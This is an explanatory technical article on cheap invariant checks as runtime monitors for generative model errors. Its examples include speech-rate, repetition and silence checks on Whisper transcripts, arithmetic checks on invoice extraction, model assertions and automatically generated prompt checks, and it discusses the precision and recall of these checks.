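# Cheap invariant checks as runtime monitors for generative model failures

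## What a cheap invariant check is and what it can show

An invariant check is a short program that tests a generative model's output against a rule that every correct output must obey. It doesn't need a reference answer, so it can run on live outputs as well as test sets. Engineers use these checks on transcripts, converted tables, calculations and other outputs that a model produces faster than people can read.

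Suppose a speech-recognition model returns a 200-word transcript of a three-second recording. That is 4,000 words a minute. Sean Shannon, who set the record for fast talking in 1995, reached 655, or about 33 words in three seconds. A program can count the words, divide by the duration and reject the transcript without analyzing the sound. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open speech-recognition model, sometimes gets stuck repeating itself, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that a single clip can yield hundreds of copies of one token (a word or piece of a word).

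### Terms and origins

An invariant is a property that every correct output must have, given the input and the task. For example, converting a table from one file format to another must preserve the number of rows, but summarising it need not. A hard check tests a rule with no legitimate exceptions, while a soft check tests a range that correct outputs sometimes leave. A runtime monitor is a check that runs on each output before or as the system delivers it. It has to be reference-free, meaning it uses only what is available at that moment.

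A hallucination is fluent output with no basis in the input or in fact, but studies differ in what they count as one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) counts any nonfactual content. For recordings without speech, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) counts any text, since the correct transcript is empty. The definition can change the measured rate a lot. When Zolkepli ran one version of Whisper on 42 clips of room tone, it produced words on 61.9% of them and some text, sometimes only a full stop, on all of them.

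Programmers have written checks like these since the first stored-program computers. In 1947, Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann drew "assertion boxes" in their flow charts to mark what must be true at a given point, and in 1949 Alan Turing proposed that programmers state assertions that someone else could verify one by one. In a modern language, an assertion is a line of code that raises an error when its condition is false. Programmers usually switch assertions off before release, but *A Practical Approach to Programming With Assertions* (Rosenblum, 1995) describes them as a potentially powerful way to detect faults even in production software, and notes how few people used them. Runtime verification is the study of checks on running systems. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart) compares it with testing and with model checking, which examines a model of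 the system in advance. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* notes that the term "verification" implies correctness only with respect to some property. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) applied assertions to learned models.

### Why an alarm proves more than a pass

An invariant is a necessary condition for correctness but almost never a sufficient one. For an input x, let C(x) be the set of correct outputs and I(x) the set of outputs that satisfy the invariant. Calling the property an invariant means claiming that C(x) is a subset of I(x), so any output outside I(x) is wrong. An output inside I(x) may still be wrong, because I(x) is usually far larger than C(x). For example, any eight English words satisfy the speed limit for a three-second clip.

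*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) uses a similar notation, with one function per constraint that equals 1 when an output breaks it. The paper defines an output as valid when it breaks none of the constraints, which may include factual consistency. A cheap check covers only the few constraints that a short program can compute, so an output that passes may still break others.

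Casting out nines, a check on arithmetic that the Indian mathematician Aryabhata II described around 950, shows that failing a check can prove an answer wrong, while passing doesn't prove it right. To check 12 × 34 = 408, you add up the digits of each number until one digit remains. 12 gives 3, 34 gives 7, and 3 × 7 = 21, which gives 3. The answer 408 also gives 3, so it passes. An answer of 418 gives 4 and must be wrong, but 480 is also wrong and passes because it gives 3. A wrong answer picked at random passes about one time in nine. An answer with two digits swapped always passes, because swapping digits doesn't change their sum. The check's recall, and therefore how much a pass is worth, depends on the kinds of mistakes the calculator makes, and the same is true for checks on a generative model.

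*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) includes a table with two Whisper errors that illustrate this in speech recognition. In the first, the transcript of a sentence about somebody called Boyd reads "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of". The speaker said ten words and the transcript has twelve, so it would pass a speed limit, but a program that counts repeated phrases would flag it. In the second, the speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" and the transcript reads "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". This transcript is grammatical, repeats nothing and has nine words for the speaker's seven, so I(x) would contain it under any reasonable rule about speed or repetition.

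Less obvious errors can be the majority. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes 301,317 runs of Whisper on sounds without speech. Of these, 121,378 produced hallucinated text. Only 9.1% of the hallucinations involved looping, so a repetition check alone would have missed most of the rest.

The proof of error is only as good as the rule. People can only speak so fast, but software can speed up a lecture or cut out its pauses, and a damaged file can report the wrong duration. At 4,000 words a minute, a sped-up recording is an unlikely explanation, since even the fastest speech on record would have to be played at six times its speed. At 300 words a minute, it is quite plausible. The same rule can therefore be hard in practice at one limit and soft at another. Strictly speaking, even a hard check proves only that either the transcript or the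 measured duration is wrong, not which one.

### Errors against the input and errors against the world

Whether any invariant exists depends largely on what the error contradicts. Some errors contradict the model's input, such as a recording or a table. The input is still available at run time, so a program can compare it with the output, for example by counting the rows in both tables or adding up both columns.

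An error against the world contradicts facts outside the input. If a user asks for the birth year of an obscure composer, 1817 and 1871 are both plausible and in the requested format, and a program often cannot tell which is right from the question and answer alone. Similarly, Mohandas points out that structured decoding guarantees that a model's output fits a grammar or schema, but not that its content is true.

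A program can catch some false claims about the world without comparing the output to an input, because the claims break a definition or a physical law, such as an energy given in metres. People can also write facts down as rules. *RvLLM* (2025) presents a system in which domain experts state constraints in a specification language. The system extracts the relevant statements from the model's context and output, derives what follows from them and queries the model further to expose contradictions. It can catch some factual errors, but only those that the experts' rules cover, and it requires additional model calls.

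Some errors that contradict the input also take more than a simple check to catch. The missing sea monkeys contradict the recording, but another person or machine has to listen to it to notice. And if a table was wrong to begin with, comparing a faithful conversion with the input can't reveal the problem, because every total matches.

### Four levels of cost

The simplest invariant checks do arithmetic on the input and output, such as counting words, summing columns or comparing units. They need only a few lines of code and no access to the model.

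The model's own scores are a step up. A language model assigns a probability to each token as it generates, and simple formulas turn these into one number for the whole output. For an output of L tokens, one such score is the geometric mean of the probabilities, (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L), and another is the smallest probability. Bouchard and Chauhan note that these scores add no latency or generation cost, but that many commercial interfaces do not expose the probabilities. A low score means that the model assigned its output a low probability, which can also happen with correct outputs, so it does not show that an invariant was broken. It is worse for a monitor when wrong outputs score as high as correct ones. Mohandas describes a generator that hallucinates 10% of the time and attaches the same confidence to good and bad outputs. A confidence threshold that accepts any of its outputs accepts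 all of them, so 10% of what users see is still wrong.

Running the same model again takes more compute because each extra answer is another generation. The usual method is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Bouchard and Chauhan drew 15 extra answers per question, while *DECK* (2026), a more recent study of language-model hallucinations, used five sampled responses. Asking a model to grade its own answer also means running it again. So do metamorphic tests, which change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output and then check for that effect.

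The most expensive level is usually a second learned model that judges the output. *DECK* gave each model's answers to four judges: the model itself, the two other models under study, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from a separate provider.

Checks based on arithmetic, the model's own scores or repeated runs count as working without a second model only if they use no other learned component, and they often do use one. Several of the agreement scores that Bouchard and Chauhan tested rely on a separate neural network to decide whether two answers contradict each other. Zolkepli finds hallucinations by looking for words where a voice activity detector called Silero detects no speech. The comparison is trivial, but Silero is itself a learned model. The forced aligners in common use, which assign each word of a transcript a start and end time in the recording, are also learned models. Perplexity scorers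 use a language model to measure how improbable a text is.

Such tools may be small and fast, and adding one may well be worthwhile. But they make errors of their own, so a catch rate that depends on one doesn't show how much arithmetic alone can catch. A loudness threshold would count as arithmetic, but it would treat music as speech.

### Measuring a check

In this invented example, a model produces 100 outputs, a soft check runs on each, and a person then grades them all.

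| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct outputs | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong, is 20%. Recall, the share of wrong outputs that raise an alarm, is 12 of 20, or 60%. The false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that raise an alarm, is 4 of 80, or 5%. Precision, the share of alarms raised by wrong outputs, is 12 of 16, or 75%. A truly hard check never raises a false alarm, so its precision is 100%. The precision of a soft check falls as wrong outputs become rarer.

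Of the 84 outputs in the "no alarm" column, 8 are wrong. The risk of error is therefore just under 10% for an output that passes the check, compared with 20% for outputs overall. A pass is useful evidence, but it is far from a guarantee.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 67%. It doesn't count the 76 correct outputs that raised no alarm. AUC suits checks that give a graded score. It is the chance that a random wrong output gets a more suspicious score than a random correct one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 50%. AUC can also be calculated for a yes-or-no check. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a wrong and a correct output. In 912 of them only the wrong output raised an alarm, and in 656 both or neither did, so the AUC is (912 + 656 / 2) / 1,600 = 77.5%.

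Bouchard and Chauhan report an AUC of 88% for the best agreement score on one set of arithmetic word problems, against 51% for the best language-model judge. The judges were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both long superseded, so this result is a poor basis for ranking today's judges.

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) studied systems that clone a voice and read a given text aloud. They flagged a clip as a likely hallucination, meaning repeated, skipped or invented words, if it lasted more than one second per word or was more than 1.5 times as long as the real recording. The second criterion can't serve as a runtime monitor because there is no real recording to compare against in use. Two of the authors then audited 100 flagged and 100 unflagged clips. They found 57 hallucinations, 54 of them in flagged clips, which gives a precision of 54%, a recall of 94.7% and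 an F1 score of 68.8% in this evenly split sample.

That recall comes from a sample in which half the clips had been flagged, a far larger share than in practice. For Qwen3-TTS, the main system in the study, the rule flagged 4.1% of clips in one of its two modes. If the audit's proportions held for 10,000 such clips, about 410 would be flagged, and about 221 of those would be hallucinations. At the audit's 3% rate, the 9,590 unflagged clips would contain about 288 more. Recall would then be 221 out of 509, or roughly 43%, so the check would miss about half of all hallucinations instead of one in twenty. The false-alarm rate would fall from 32% in the audit to about 2%. The 43% is a rough figure because the 3% rate rests on three clips and may not hold for this system. An audit of this kind can estimate recall reliably only if it weights flagged and unflagged clips by how often each occurs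 in use.

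## Writing checks from what the task must preserve

Writing an invariant check takes five steps:

1. State what the task may change and what it must keep.
2. Turn each property it must keep into a test.
3. List the legitimate exceptions.
4. Mark the test hard or soft.
5. Try it on outputs known to be good and outputs known to be bad.

The code is usually short. Most of the work goes into deciding what the task really requires and thinking of the exceptions.

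### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a language model reads PDF invoices and fills in a record with the supplier, the dates, the bank account, each line item and the totals. One invoice lists 12 hinges at €4.50 each (€54.00) and 3 hours of fitting at €40.00 an hour (€120.00). The subtotal is €174.00, tax at 20% adds €34.80, and the total is €208.80.

The model may change the layout, the date format and the decimal separator, and it may leave out the terms and conditions. It must keep every line, every amount and the account number as the supplier printed them, including any mistakes. If the supplier added up wrongly and printed a total of €218.80, 218.80 is the correct value to extract.

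A program can therefore check that each extracted amount appears in the PDF's text. It can multiply each quantity by its price, add up the lines, add the tax and compare the result with the total. It can also check that the due date is no earlier than the invoice date and that the account number has a valid checksum.

Most of these tests have exceptions. The model may fill in 0.00 for a delivery charge that the invoice doesn't mention. A discount may be listed separately from the line items. Some suppliers round the tax on each line and others round it once at the end, so totals can differ by a few cents. A scanned invoice may have no text to search, so a character-recognition model has to supply it, and the check then depends on a second learned model.

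Some exceptions can go into the rule, such as a tolerance of one cent per line. Others need their own rule. Credit notes, for example, cancel earlier invoices and can have negative totals. Hiller, in *Executable Assertions for Detecting Data Errors in Embedded Control Systems*, gives each monitored value a separate set of limits for each of the system's operating modes. An invoice checker could treat "credit note" as one such mode.

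The search for amounts is a hard check. Once the program allows for zeros and number formats, an amount that appears nowhere on the invoice must be wrong. The sum is a soft check, because suppliers make mistakes, and an accurate record of an incorrect invoice fails it. If the model's task were to write the invoice, the sum would be a hard check.

In the last step, someone compares a few hundred records with their invoices and runs the program on the correct ones. Any alarm is then a false alarm, and it usually means the list is missing an exception. If 300 correct records pass without an alarm, the false-alarm rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence, provided the records are typical.

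The engineer then damages copies of the correct records and counts how many each check catches. A copy with the price of a hinge changed to €4.60 fails both the search and the multiplication, since 12 × 4.60 is 55.20. A copy with the quantity and price swapped passes both, because 4.50 × 12 is still 54.00 and both numbers are on the invoice. A rule that quantities must be whole numbers would catch that mistake, but it would also reject 2.5 hours of fitting.

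### Five kinds of check

It helps to go through the following kinds of check in turn, because people tend to think of one or two and stop.

| Kind | What it tests | On the invoice | A wrong record that passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounds | A value lies within a range | The invoice date is not in the future | A different past date |
| Conservation | Something in the input survives in the output | Every amount in the record appears in the PDF | Tax and subtotal in each other's fields |
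| Type and dimension | A value has the right form or unit | The total is a number in a known currency | 280.80 for 208.80 |
| Redundancy | Two parts of the output agree | Quantity times price equals the line total | Quantity and price exchanged |
| Continuity | Successive outputs change only in permitted ways | The account number matches the supplier's last invoice | The same misreading every month |

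A limit on speaking speed is a bound, and a rule against expressing energies in metres is a dimension check. The continuity check on the account number is soft because suppliers do change banks, but its alarms are worth investigating for other reasons too.

Redundancy checks can be very strong when someone designed the redundancy for checking. An international bank account number (IBAN) contains two check digits. To test it, a program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces letters with numbers and divides by 97. A valid number leaves a remainder of 1, and a random wrong one does so about one time in 97. Unlike casting out nines, this check always catches a swap of two different neighbouring digits. Swapping digits a and b changes the number by 9 × (a − b) times a power of ten, which is never a multiple of 97.

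### Tight rules and loose rules

Checks with stricter rules catch more errors. Hiller measured this in 2000 on the computers of an aircraft-arresting system, which stops a plane on a runway by braking a cable. The system did not involve generative models, but Hiller planted errors and counted how many the checks caught, which measured recall directly.

Hiller wrote checks for seven of the system's 24 internal values and flipped single bits in those seven over 2,800 simulated landings. The checks on three counters caught every error, because a counter can only rise by a small amount at a time. Three of the other checks monitored pressures, which can rise and fall within wide limits. When run alone, these caught between 11% and 56% of the errors in their own values. They tended to miss flips in the lowest bits, where the change may look like sensor noise. All seven checks together caught 74%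 of the errors, and over 99% of those that made the system fail, for example by stopping the plane too abruptly.

When Hiller flipped bits at random places in memory, the same checks caught only 10.6% of all the errors and 39% of those that led to a failure. Even this test was more lenient than output checking, because Hiller repeated each error every 20 milliseconds and counted it as caught if any check raised an alarm within 40 seconds. A check on an invoice has only one chance to catch an error.

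The same pattern should hold for an invoice. A limit on dates will catch the year 2062 but not the 13th misread as the 18th, and no check on the amounts will catch an error in the delivery address.

### How well programmers write checks

In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), Nancy Leveson, Stephen Cha, John Knight and Timothy Shimeall asked 24 programmers to write checks for an aerospace application, first from the specification alone and then with an existing program in front of them. The checks exposed faults that comparing 28 independently written versions of the program on a million random inputs had not revealed.

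But the programmers' checks varied greatly in effectiveness. Some checks missed errors they could have caught because the programmer had put them in the wrong place, and many alarms were false. Checks written from the specification alone were also less effective than a combination of specification-based and code-based checks. This last result is a problem for monitoring generative models, which have no readable code to base checks on. Their checks usually have to be based on the specification, the input and the output alone.

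### Model assertions

In their 2020 study of model assertions, Kang and colleagues wrote six checks with help from model users who had noticed recurring errors. For each check, they sampled 50 alarms and looked at whether the model's output was wrong.

| Alarm when | Lines of code, with helper functions | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A face in a TV news scene stays in place but changes identity, gender or hair colour | 39 | 100% |
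| A heart-rhythm label switches and switches back within 30 seconds | 50 | 100% |
| A vehicle in a video vanishes and returns too quickly | 60 | 96% |
| A vehicle in a video appears only briefly | 35 | 88% |
| Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 28 | 100% |
| A laser sensor and a camera disagree about a vehicle | 28 | 98% |

Four of the six are continuity checks. Kang and colleagues found that a developer could specify such a check with two short functions and a time limit. One function identifies the object, the other lists the attributes that should stay the same, and the time limit sets how quickly the object may appear and disappear.

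Nine of the 300 sampled alarms were false by this measure. The two checks on vehicles that appear and disappear raised eight of them. In all eight, the inconsistency was real, but it came from the code that decides whether boxes in different frames show the same vehicle, not from the vehicle-detection model.

The checks also found errors that a confidence threshold would have missed. In the video task, some of the wrong boxes had higher confidence scores than 94% of the model's detections.

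Kang and colleagues measured precision but not recall, so the number of wrong outputs that raised no alarm is unknown. There could have been many, because a detector that misses a parked car in every frame is perfectly consistent. The precision figures are also limited, since fifty correct alarms out of fifty are compatible with a true precision of about 94%, and the TV news footage consisted of segments already known to be problematic, which makes high precision easier to reach. None of the models generated text. All but one were perception models, which label images and laser scans, and the exception classified heart signals.

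Writing rules by hand requires someone to know which values are plausible. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) estimate plausibility from existing data. Their system, Fixy, learns that a vehicle speed of 30 mph is likely and 300 mph is not, and ranks labels by how improbable they are. Its precision was up to twice that of the earlier model assertions, and it found labelling errors in 70% of the scenes in a popular self-driving dataset. Learned rules like these are always soft, since an unusual value may be correct. They can also accept errors that are common in the data they were learned from.

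### Checks generated from prompts

Developers who build on language models have often already written rules for a good output in their prompts. When someone adds "not exceeding 100 words" to a prompt for film recommendations, an earlier output was probably too long. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses such edits to generate checks automatically. For each edit in a prompt's version history, the system uses GPT-4 to identify what the edit implies about a good output, and then to write a Python function that tests for it.

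They tried this on nine pipelines, each a prompt that a language model applies to many inputs. About 75 outputs per pipeline were labelled good or bad, and GPT-4 produced between 15 and 106 candidate checks for each pipeline. An output was flagged if any check in the set failed, so the study's "false failure rate" is the false-alarm rate of the whole set. The figures below are averages over the nine pipelines.

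| Checks kept | Average false-alarm rate | Range | Average recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All candidates | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every check with a false-alarm rate of at most 25% on its own | 32% | 0–88% | nearly 100% |
| The smallest set with at least 60% recall and at most 25% false alarms | 12% | 0–25% | 75% |
| A set within the same limits that also covers failures absent from the examples | 10% | 0–22% | 93% |

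Using every candidate check was useless, because in each pipeline at least one check failed on every output. Some checks crashed, which counted as an alarm, and others required an exact phrase that the model never produced. In an earlier public version, GPT-4 had implemented the instruction to avoid unrelated ideas as a search for phrases such as "unrelated" in the response.

Removing the bad checks one at a time didn't solve the problem either. In a pipeline that suggests outfits, 67 checks were each acceptable alone, but together they flagged 88% of the good outputs, as expected when small error rates add up. If 67 checks each flagged 3% of good outputs, independently of one another, together they would flag 1 − 0.97⁶⁷, or 87%. An engineer therefore has to test the set as a whole and justify each new soft check.

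Shankar and colleagues treat the choice of checks as an optimisation problem. The smallest set that meets the limits tends to have only a few checks. For a pipeline that writes welcome emails to new customers, a single check caught all 55 bad examples and flagged none of the 43 good ones. The bad examples were presumably much alike, and this method would discard a useful check, such as a length limit, if none of them failed it.

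The version in the last row of the table avoids this by asking GPT-4 which checks make others unnecessary. For example, a check that the output is a list with at least two items already covers a check that it is a list. The system can safely drop the weaker check, but it tries to keep any that might catch a failure the others miss.

An average false-alarm rate of 10% is a large improvement on 32%, but it would still be too high for many live systems, and the rate in the outfit pipeline was 22%. The figures are probably optimistic, because Shankar and colleagues measured them on the same examples they had used to choose the checks. They also include checks that are not cheap in the sense used here, since many of the generated functions call a second language model to answer a question, such as whether the response is concise.

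The kind of check a developer picks can matter a lot. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) compares a rule-based check with a language-model judge on code that models had rewritten for a changed programming library. A hallucination here is a use of the library that its interface doesn't support. The rule-based check raised no false alarms. The judge raised eight on code by Qwen2.5 and ten on code by Codestral, where false alarms made up half of its flags. It also missed real hallucinations in both sets. The rule-based check missed some too, mainly wrong argument types and invented methods that shared a name with a real one. Both code-writing models date from 2024, so newer ones may make different mistakes.

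For a broader view of what developers might want to check, Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025) collected 2,087 prompts in *PROMPTEVALS* and used GPT-4o to generate 12,623 criteria for them, reviewing samples by hand. A short program can test some of their categories, such as an output's format, its length, or whether it picks one of the permitted options. Style, relevance and factual accuracy usually need a model or a person. For a prompt that asks for at most five highlights from a financial table, they class the limit of five as a good criterion and "specific and not overly broad" as a bad one, because it is vague and hard to measure. But they also accept "professional tone", which no simple program can test reliably.

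Vir and colleagues then trained two small models to propose criteria. The proposed criteria scored 0.82 for similarity to the reference list, compared with 0.68 for those GPT-4o proposed in a single step. The score compares only wording and meaning, so a criterion can match the reference perfectly and still be implemented as a function that searches for the word "unrelated". Nobody ran the resulting checks on outputs, so their false-failure rate is unknown.

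Having a programmer read the generated checks is a weak safeguard. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged conditions that a language model had written for the results of functions. They recognised 74% of the correct conditions and did much worse on the incorrect ones. Their ratings of how complete a condition was correlated at only 0.18 with the number of planted bugs it could detect. Think-aloud interviews with ten developers suggest one reason is that they often compared the condition with the documentation clause by clause, which can make a wrong condition look right.

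Running the checks is more informative. *AssertCoder* (2025) describes a system that does this automatically for hardware designs. A language model writes the assertions, and the system plants errors in copies of the design and tests which assertions fail. It removes any assertion that catches nothing and gives the model details of the errors that no assertion caught, so the model can write better ones. It also runs every assertion on the original design to look for false alarms. Some of these failures reveal real flaws in the design, so when a new check fails on a "known good" output, it is worth examining the output before loosening the rule.

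## Checking transcripts by speech rate, repetition and silence

A recording limits what its transcript can contain. Nobody speaks 4,000 words a minute or says the same sentence forty times without a pause, and a silent recording contains no words. Short programs can test for these errors, and they reliably catch the most absurd transcripts. They do much worse on ordinary speech, where the model may invent only a single word, such as "okay".

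### Why speech recognisers write text over silence

Whisper consists of an encoder, which turns sound into numbers, and a decoder, which uses those numbers to write text one token at a time. Like a language model, the decoder picks a likely next token at each step, given the sound and the text so far. Even if the sound contains no speech, some tokens are more likely than others, so the decoder writes one. Zolkepli points out that the decoder can't write silence and can only stop, which is what it does worst.

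OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio and text from the internet without checking the pairs by hand. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that stretches of silence, noise or music may have been paired with arbitrary text. That text probably came from subtitle files. In *The Sound of Silence*, Healy (2025) collects reports from users who found that Whisper transcribes complete silence as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar" in Arabic. In German it outputs a subtitle credit for the broadcaster ZDF, and Romanian transcripts sometimes end with a request to like and subscribe.

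Hallucinations may come from a small part of the model. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) tested the decoder's 20 attention heads, which weigh earlier text, by switching them off one at a time. Three of the heads accounted for over 75% of the hallucinations on a set of city noises.

Noise produces false transcripts more often than silence does. Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of Zolkepli's room-tone clips, 97.0% of 600 music clips (a few of which may contain singing) and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports lower rates for the same model, between 21% and 76% depending on the collection of sounds, probably in part because it counts only the text left after Whisper's own silence rule has run.

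### Characters per second

A speech-rate check can count characters instead of words, which is more practical because Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words. But each writing system needs its own limit because one Chinese character represents much more speech than one Latin letter.

An English word is about six characters long, including the space, so 150 words a minute is about 15 characters per second. A limit of 25 characters per second would allow roughly 250 words a minute.

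| Clip | Transcript | Characters per second | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds of speech | A loop of 320 characters | 32 | Alarm |
| 12 seconds of speech | 150 characters the speaker said and 20 invented ones | 14.2 (12.5 without the invention) | Pass |
| 30 seconds of noise | "thanks for watching" | 0.6 | Pass |

The loop fails this check, but the check is soft because some people can speak at 32 characters per second, or about 320 words a minute. A limit that even the fastest talker on record could not exceed would have to be about 65 characters per second, and the loop would pass that check.

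The invented text in the 12-second clip passes because the check averages it with the real speech. At a limit of 25 characters per second, the clip can contain up to 300 characters, so the model could invent as much text as the speaker said before the program raised an alarm.

A lower limit on speech rate can catch a transcript that reads "thanks for watching" over half a minute of noise, which an upper limit can't. The lower limit will also flag a correct transcript of someone who says "yes" and then thinks for 30 seconds.

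### Word durations

Whisper can estimate when each word starts and ends, which allows a more local check. An optional setting looks for words with a low probability or a very short or very long duration, and skips segments that look like hallucinations and have silence around them, according to a guide to Whisper's transcription function on Mintlify, a site that hosts software documentation. "Thanks for watching" can't fill 30 seconds at a natural pace, so either one of the words lasts far too long or there is silence on at least one side. Estimating the word times adds 20–30% to the processing time.

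This check is weak because the word times come from the same model that invented the words. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) shows an example from Voxtral-3B, a newer model that accepts speech. The attention of one head normally moves forward through the recording as the text grows, but during a hallucination it falls back to the start. Word times that depend on attention may therefore be least reliable during hallucinations, which the check is meant to catch.

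### Repetition and compression

The simplest way to find a loop is to count how often the same sequence of words, usually five, comes back. Another is to compress the text, since compression programs save space by storing repeated passages only once. Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* gives the formula that Whisper uses:

compression ratio = length of the text / length of the compressed text

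"Thank you for watching" has 22 characters but compresses to 30 bytes because the compressed format has a fixed overhead, so its compression ratio is 0.7. Ten copies in a row have 229 characters but compress to only about 33 bytes, a ratio of about 7. With Whisper's limit of 2.4, three copies pass at about 2.1 and four fail at about 2.8. A short loop at the end of a long passage of ordinary speech can also pass because the ordinary speech keeps the overall ratio low, just as it can keep the overall speech rate within a limit when the invented text is short.

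Catching loops is worthwhile even when they are rare, because one loop can contain hundreds of wrong words. The usual measure of transcript quality is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Extra words can push it above 100%. One Malay version of Whisper had a rate of 60.7% on real Malaysian speech. When Zolkepli dropped the roughly 1% of clips in which the same token appeared six or more times in a row, the rate fell to 33.9%.

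People also repeat themselves on purpose, so the limit has to allow for that. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) describes a sensible way to set it. Its loop check counts repeated five-word sequences. An inspection of 100 transcripts found up to five in normal ones, because commands to voice assistants repeat phrases deliberately. The limits were fixed before the main experiment. Looser and stricter limits changed how many loops the check found, but the main comparison held.

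Zolkepli tested repetition more directly, with 1,440 clips that repeat a sound an exact number of times. Whisper's turbo version wrote at least 18 times too many repeats in about 5% of cases, while large-v3 wrote no more than the correct number in about 95% of cases. A model can also fail this test by writing nothing, which a program that only looks for loops will miss.

### Whisper's built-in rules

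Whisper already runs some of these checks on itself. It works through a recording in windows of 30 seconds. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced it, gives these rules for long recordings:

- Start at temperature 0, which means choosing the most probable text.
- Try again if the average log probability of the tokens is below −1 or the compression ratio is above 2.4. Raise the temperature by 0.2 each time, up to 1.0, which makes the choice of words more random.
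- Treat the window as silent if the model gives "no speech" a probability above 0.6 and the average log probability is below −1.

An average log probability of −1 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is about 37%. The silence rule uses two conditions because OpenAI found that the no-speech probability alone was not reliable enough.

The GDELT Project's *Experiments With Whisper ASR* quotes Whisper's creators as saying that retrying at a higher temperature makes a loop less likely but also makes the text less likely to be correct. A monitor should therefore record which segments needed several attempts. OpenAI's paper calls its retry and silence rules a workaround. In its tests on seven sets of long recordings, adding the retry rule to a decoder that already compared several candidate texts didn't change any of the word error rates. The silence rule lowered the average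 from 10.6% to 10.2%.

Aparin and colleagues explain why the silence rule so often fails. Hallucinated text tends to have a high average log probability, since the model assigns high probability to stock phrases. The no-speech probability for the same clip can also be unexpectedly low. Either condition is enough to let the text through.

Changing the threshold helps some versions of Whisper. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* includes this test on the medium-sized one:

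| No-speech threshold | Non-speech clips that still produce text | Speech clips rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 42.8% | 0.09% |
| 0.6 (default) | 29.5% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 20.4% | 0.35% |
| 0.4 | 13.1% | 0.80% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.4 seemed to work well in this test, but the speech came from audiobooks, which are exceptionally clear, so the result may not hold for other recordings. Changing the threshold had little effect on the larger model, large-v3, which still wrote text on 46.0% of non-speech clips at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 47.2% at the default.

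These rules are part of the program that runs Whisper, not the model itself. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular system for serving models to many users, exposes none of Whisper's thresholds, so a company that moves Whisper to vLLM can lose all the checks with the same model. The compression check is easy to restore because it needs only the text.

### Looking for silence in the recording

A program can also check for silence without relying on Whisper. Digital audio is a list of numbers, and if they are all zero, the recording is silent and any transcript of it is wrong. A proposed change to whisper.cpp, a version of Whisper written in C++, adds this check in 45 lines. According to the proposal, the no-speech probability can stay below 0.6 on complete silence when the user has set the language in advance. The check catches a muted channel but misses the faint hiss of an empty room.

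For noisier audio, engineers generally use a voice activity detector, which works well on clear cases. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, a detector reduced the share of non-speech clips on which Whisper large-v3 produced text from 47.2% to 5.2%, and it rejected none of the audiobook speech.

Silence checks are less reliable on quiet speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares nine ways of running Whisper for live dictation. OpenAI's hosted model, Whisper-1, produced text on all ten clips without speech, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." When the Silero detector held back segments without speech, Whisper-1 produced no text on these clips. But Silero recognised only 37% of short windows of whispering as speech, compared with 79% for another detector, TEN. Even with a low threshold, which makes Silero more sensitive, the word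 error rate on whispered speech was 41.1%, compared with 10–11% with TEN.

### Lists of stock phrases

Speech recognisers often hallucinate the same phrases, so a program can check each transcript against a list of them. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people mark the hallucinated words in seven speech recognisers' transcripts of company earnings calls. On average, a model's ten most common hallucinations made up 55% of its total, and its 30 most common made up 75%.

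A list of the phrases that transcription models most often invent would include "you", "thank you", "okay" and "good". People say these all the time on earnings calls, so a program that flags every "thank you" will mostly flag words that someone actually said.

Zolkepli tested a merged list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages on clips with and without speech. On 4,421 real clips in which a voice detector had found no speech, large-v3 wrote words every time, and 53.6% of its outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list, compared with 72.1% for turbo. On clips with speech from the same collection, only about 18–22% of outputs matched. A match is therefore good evidence of an error when a clip is known to be blank, but the list is hardly needed then, because any text is wrong. It may be most useful when the voice detector is unsure.

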